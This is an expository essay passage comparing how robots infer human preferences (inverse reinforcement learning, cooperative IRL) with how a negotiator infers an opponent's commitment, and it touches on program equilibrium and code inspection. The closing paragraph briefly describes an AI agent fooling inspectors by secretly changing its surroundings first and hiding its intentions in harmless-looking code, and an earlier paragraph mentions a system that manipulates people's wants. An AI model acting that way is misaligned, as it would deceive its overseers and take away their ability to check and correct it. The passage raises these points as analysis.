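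The machine can also ask the person for more evidence. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot how to carry a cup across a table and passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In the paper's model, her behaviour depends only on how much she cares about a feature multiplied by how much attention she pays to it, so if either is zero, the robot can't learn the other from her demonstrations. The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, says which one it is uncertain about, and asks for more demonstrations.

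Merker and colleagues assume that the robot starts with a suitable list of features and that people attend to whatever it mentions. They tested the idea on 12 people with a real robot arm. On a normalised scale, the average reward from the robot's choices rose by 0.021 when it named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. The gain was small, and the experimenters made sure that the robot always named the right feature. They had also told the participants that all four goals mattered, so the experiment did not test whether a question can reveal real indifference.

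### Point by point

The manager has many of the same difficulties as these machines, but the person she is observing has different interests, and she needs a different kind of answer.

| | A person teaching a machine | An opponent in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Does the subject want the observer to understand it? | Usually, though it may explain itself badly | Only when this brings a better deal |
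| Does it react to being modelled? | It may demonstrate more clearly | It may imitate another type |
| What does the observer need? | A judgement of what is good for the subject | A forecast of what the subject will do |
| Can the observer vary the situation? | Yes, and it can also ask | Sometimes, but the subject may recognise a test |
| What does an error cost? | The machine works for the wrong goal | A needless fight or a needless concession |

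A strategic subject would quickly undermine a method that learns from examples. Suppose the manager collects 100 cases of unions that refused in private and whose motives later became known, and 70 of them were committed. A system that learned from these cases would give the next union that refuses in private a 0.7 probability of being committed. But if strategic unions find out how the system works, many that would have accepted in private will refuse. The system will still give 0.7 when there are 140 strategic refusals for every 70 committed ones, although the true probability is then about 0.33.

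People who teach machines can also be hard to study, because a machine can influence the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, then infers from their purchases that they really like the product. A more powerful system might push people towards wants that are easier to satisfy.

Varying the situation also helps more with inferring commitment than with learning values. Each new situation shows the observer what the subject does in it. The manager mainly wants to know whether the union would yield without an audience or after seeing the accounts, so these observations give her most of what she needs. A machine trying to learn the union's values could not work out which of the union's acts were good for the union, even from a complete record of its behaviour.

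The harm an error does depends partly on whether the observer can recover from it. A person who sees a robot put a cup too close to her laptop can correct it, and both will be better off, whereas an opponent has no reason to correct a manager who has offered too much. But if a machine controls something important and people cannot easily interrupt it, a wrong reward function could do damage for much longer than a strike.

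### When a forecast is enough

An observer can predict behaviour without knowing the reward behind it, as long as every explanation that fits past behaviour predicts the same act in the next situation. If the union has always refused, the manager can predict that it will refuse her next offer, and plan for a strike, without knowing whether it loves refusing, hates it or has no preference.

The manager's forecast can fail if the next situation is unlike any in the record. The proposer in Clifton's example could have predicted every ordinary answer correctly and still been wrong about the round known to be the last. A long run of successful forecasts is therefore good evidence only about situations like those already forecast. The manager should be much less confident if she is about to offer a new kind of deal, or if the union has just learned that this will be its last negotiation with her.

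The difficulty is greater when several agents respond to one another. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method for inferring rewards from play in such games. It concludes that the recovered rewards can meet the technical requirements and still fail to capture how the game works. However, in some games, including auctions, the method can recover the rewards uniquely.

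A mediator acting in the union's interests would need more than a forecast of its behaviour, because he would have to decide whether to help it keep refusing or help it find a way to stop. Resolve, strategy and mistaken belief lead to the same predictions about the union but support opposite decisions about how to help it. A machine meant to help people faces the same problem, as would the manager if she wanted a settlement that was good for the drivers as well as acceptable to them.

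### Teaching and misleading

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try to make inference easier by having the person and the machine cooperate. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the two play a game in which both receive the same reward but only the person knows the reward function. This gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, so nobody has to program either goal.

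In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. The robot would conclude that she preferred paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. But if she makes one of each, a robot that knows she is teaching will make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items to gain 3.2 on the robot's. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she would not do this, because it treats her as acting alone.

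A reader of a research overview from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, asked whether this approach could also help agents understand one another. The reader distinguished agents that deliberately misrepresent their preferences from agents that fail to communicate them. The approach could help with failures to communicate. If the union refuses because it has misread a clause, and a strike would hurt both sides, the manager gains by asking the union which clause worries it, and the union gains by answering.

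A company and a union do not share a reward, so the union can gain by misleading the company's negotiators. Suppose the company gives each union the smallest share that it thinks the union will accept, and some unions would accept 0.3 while others need 0.5. With a shared reward, a union that would accept 0.3 could safely say so. In a real negotiation, it gains 0.2 by acting like a union that needs 0.5. If the negotiators assumed that the union was teaching them what it would accept, this deception would be more profitable.

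The same problem can arise when a machine learns from several people. If it allocates shifts to drivers according to how much each dislikes early mornings, every driver has a reason to exaggerate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending their approach to groups with competing aims by drawing on *mechanism design*, the study of rules that give people reasons to act as the designer wants.

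The Center on Long-Term Risk also proposes that agents agree in advance on an explicit model of their situation, including how likely each kind of private information is. This could prevent conflicts caused by different starting probabilities. The overview acknowledges that it would not resolve a conflict between agents that had already bound themselves to incompatible demands.

### Reading the code

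If the agents are computer programs, an observer may have evidence besides their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only two particular cards in Bob's hand could beat hers, but he has been betting as though he holds them. Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both explanations, even though her reward function in one is the exact opposite of that in the other.

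Her call does not show which is right, but her code might. One program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below half. Even then, a reader has to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

An observer may be able to tell whether a program is committed without knowing its goals. She can check whether it contains an instruction to refuse any offer below half, and whether anything else in the program overrides that instruction. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes research on *program equilibrium*, in which each program can read the other's code and base its choice on what it finds. For example, a program could agree to an equal split only with programs that would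 do the same.

Inspection works best with short, clearly written programs. Developers train today's leading AI systems on huge amounts of data instead of writing out their rules, so these systems can be very hard to interpret. *Commitment and credibility* compares the problem to neuroscience, where researchers still cannot explain most of what a worm does from a complete map of its 302 neurons. An inspector may be able to explain some of a system's past decisions but not predict what it will do in a particular negotiation.

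An agent could also prepare for the inspection by secretly changing something in its surroundings that will affect its later behaviour, then making itself easy to inspect. If it is more capable than the inspector, it might hide its intentions in code that looks harmless. Several agents could pay for a more powerful system to inspect them all, but this might cost more than they would gain by trusting one another.
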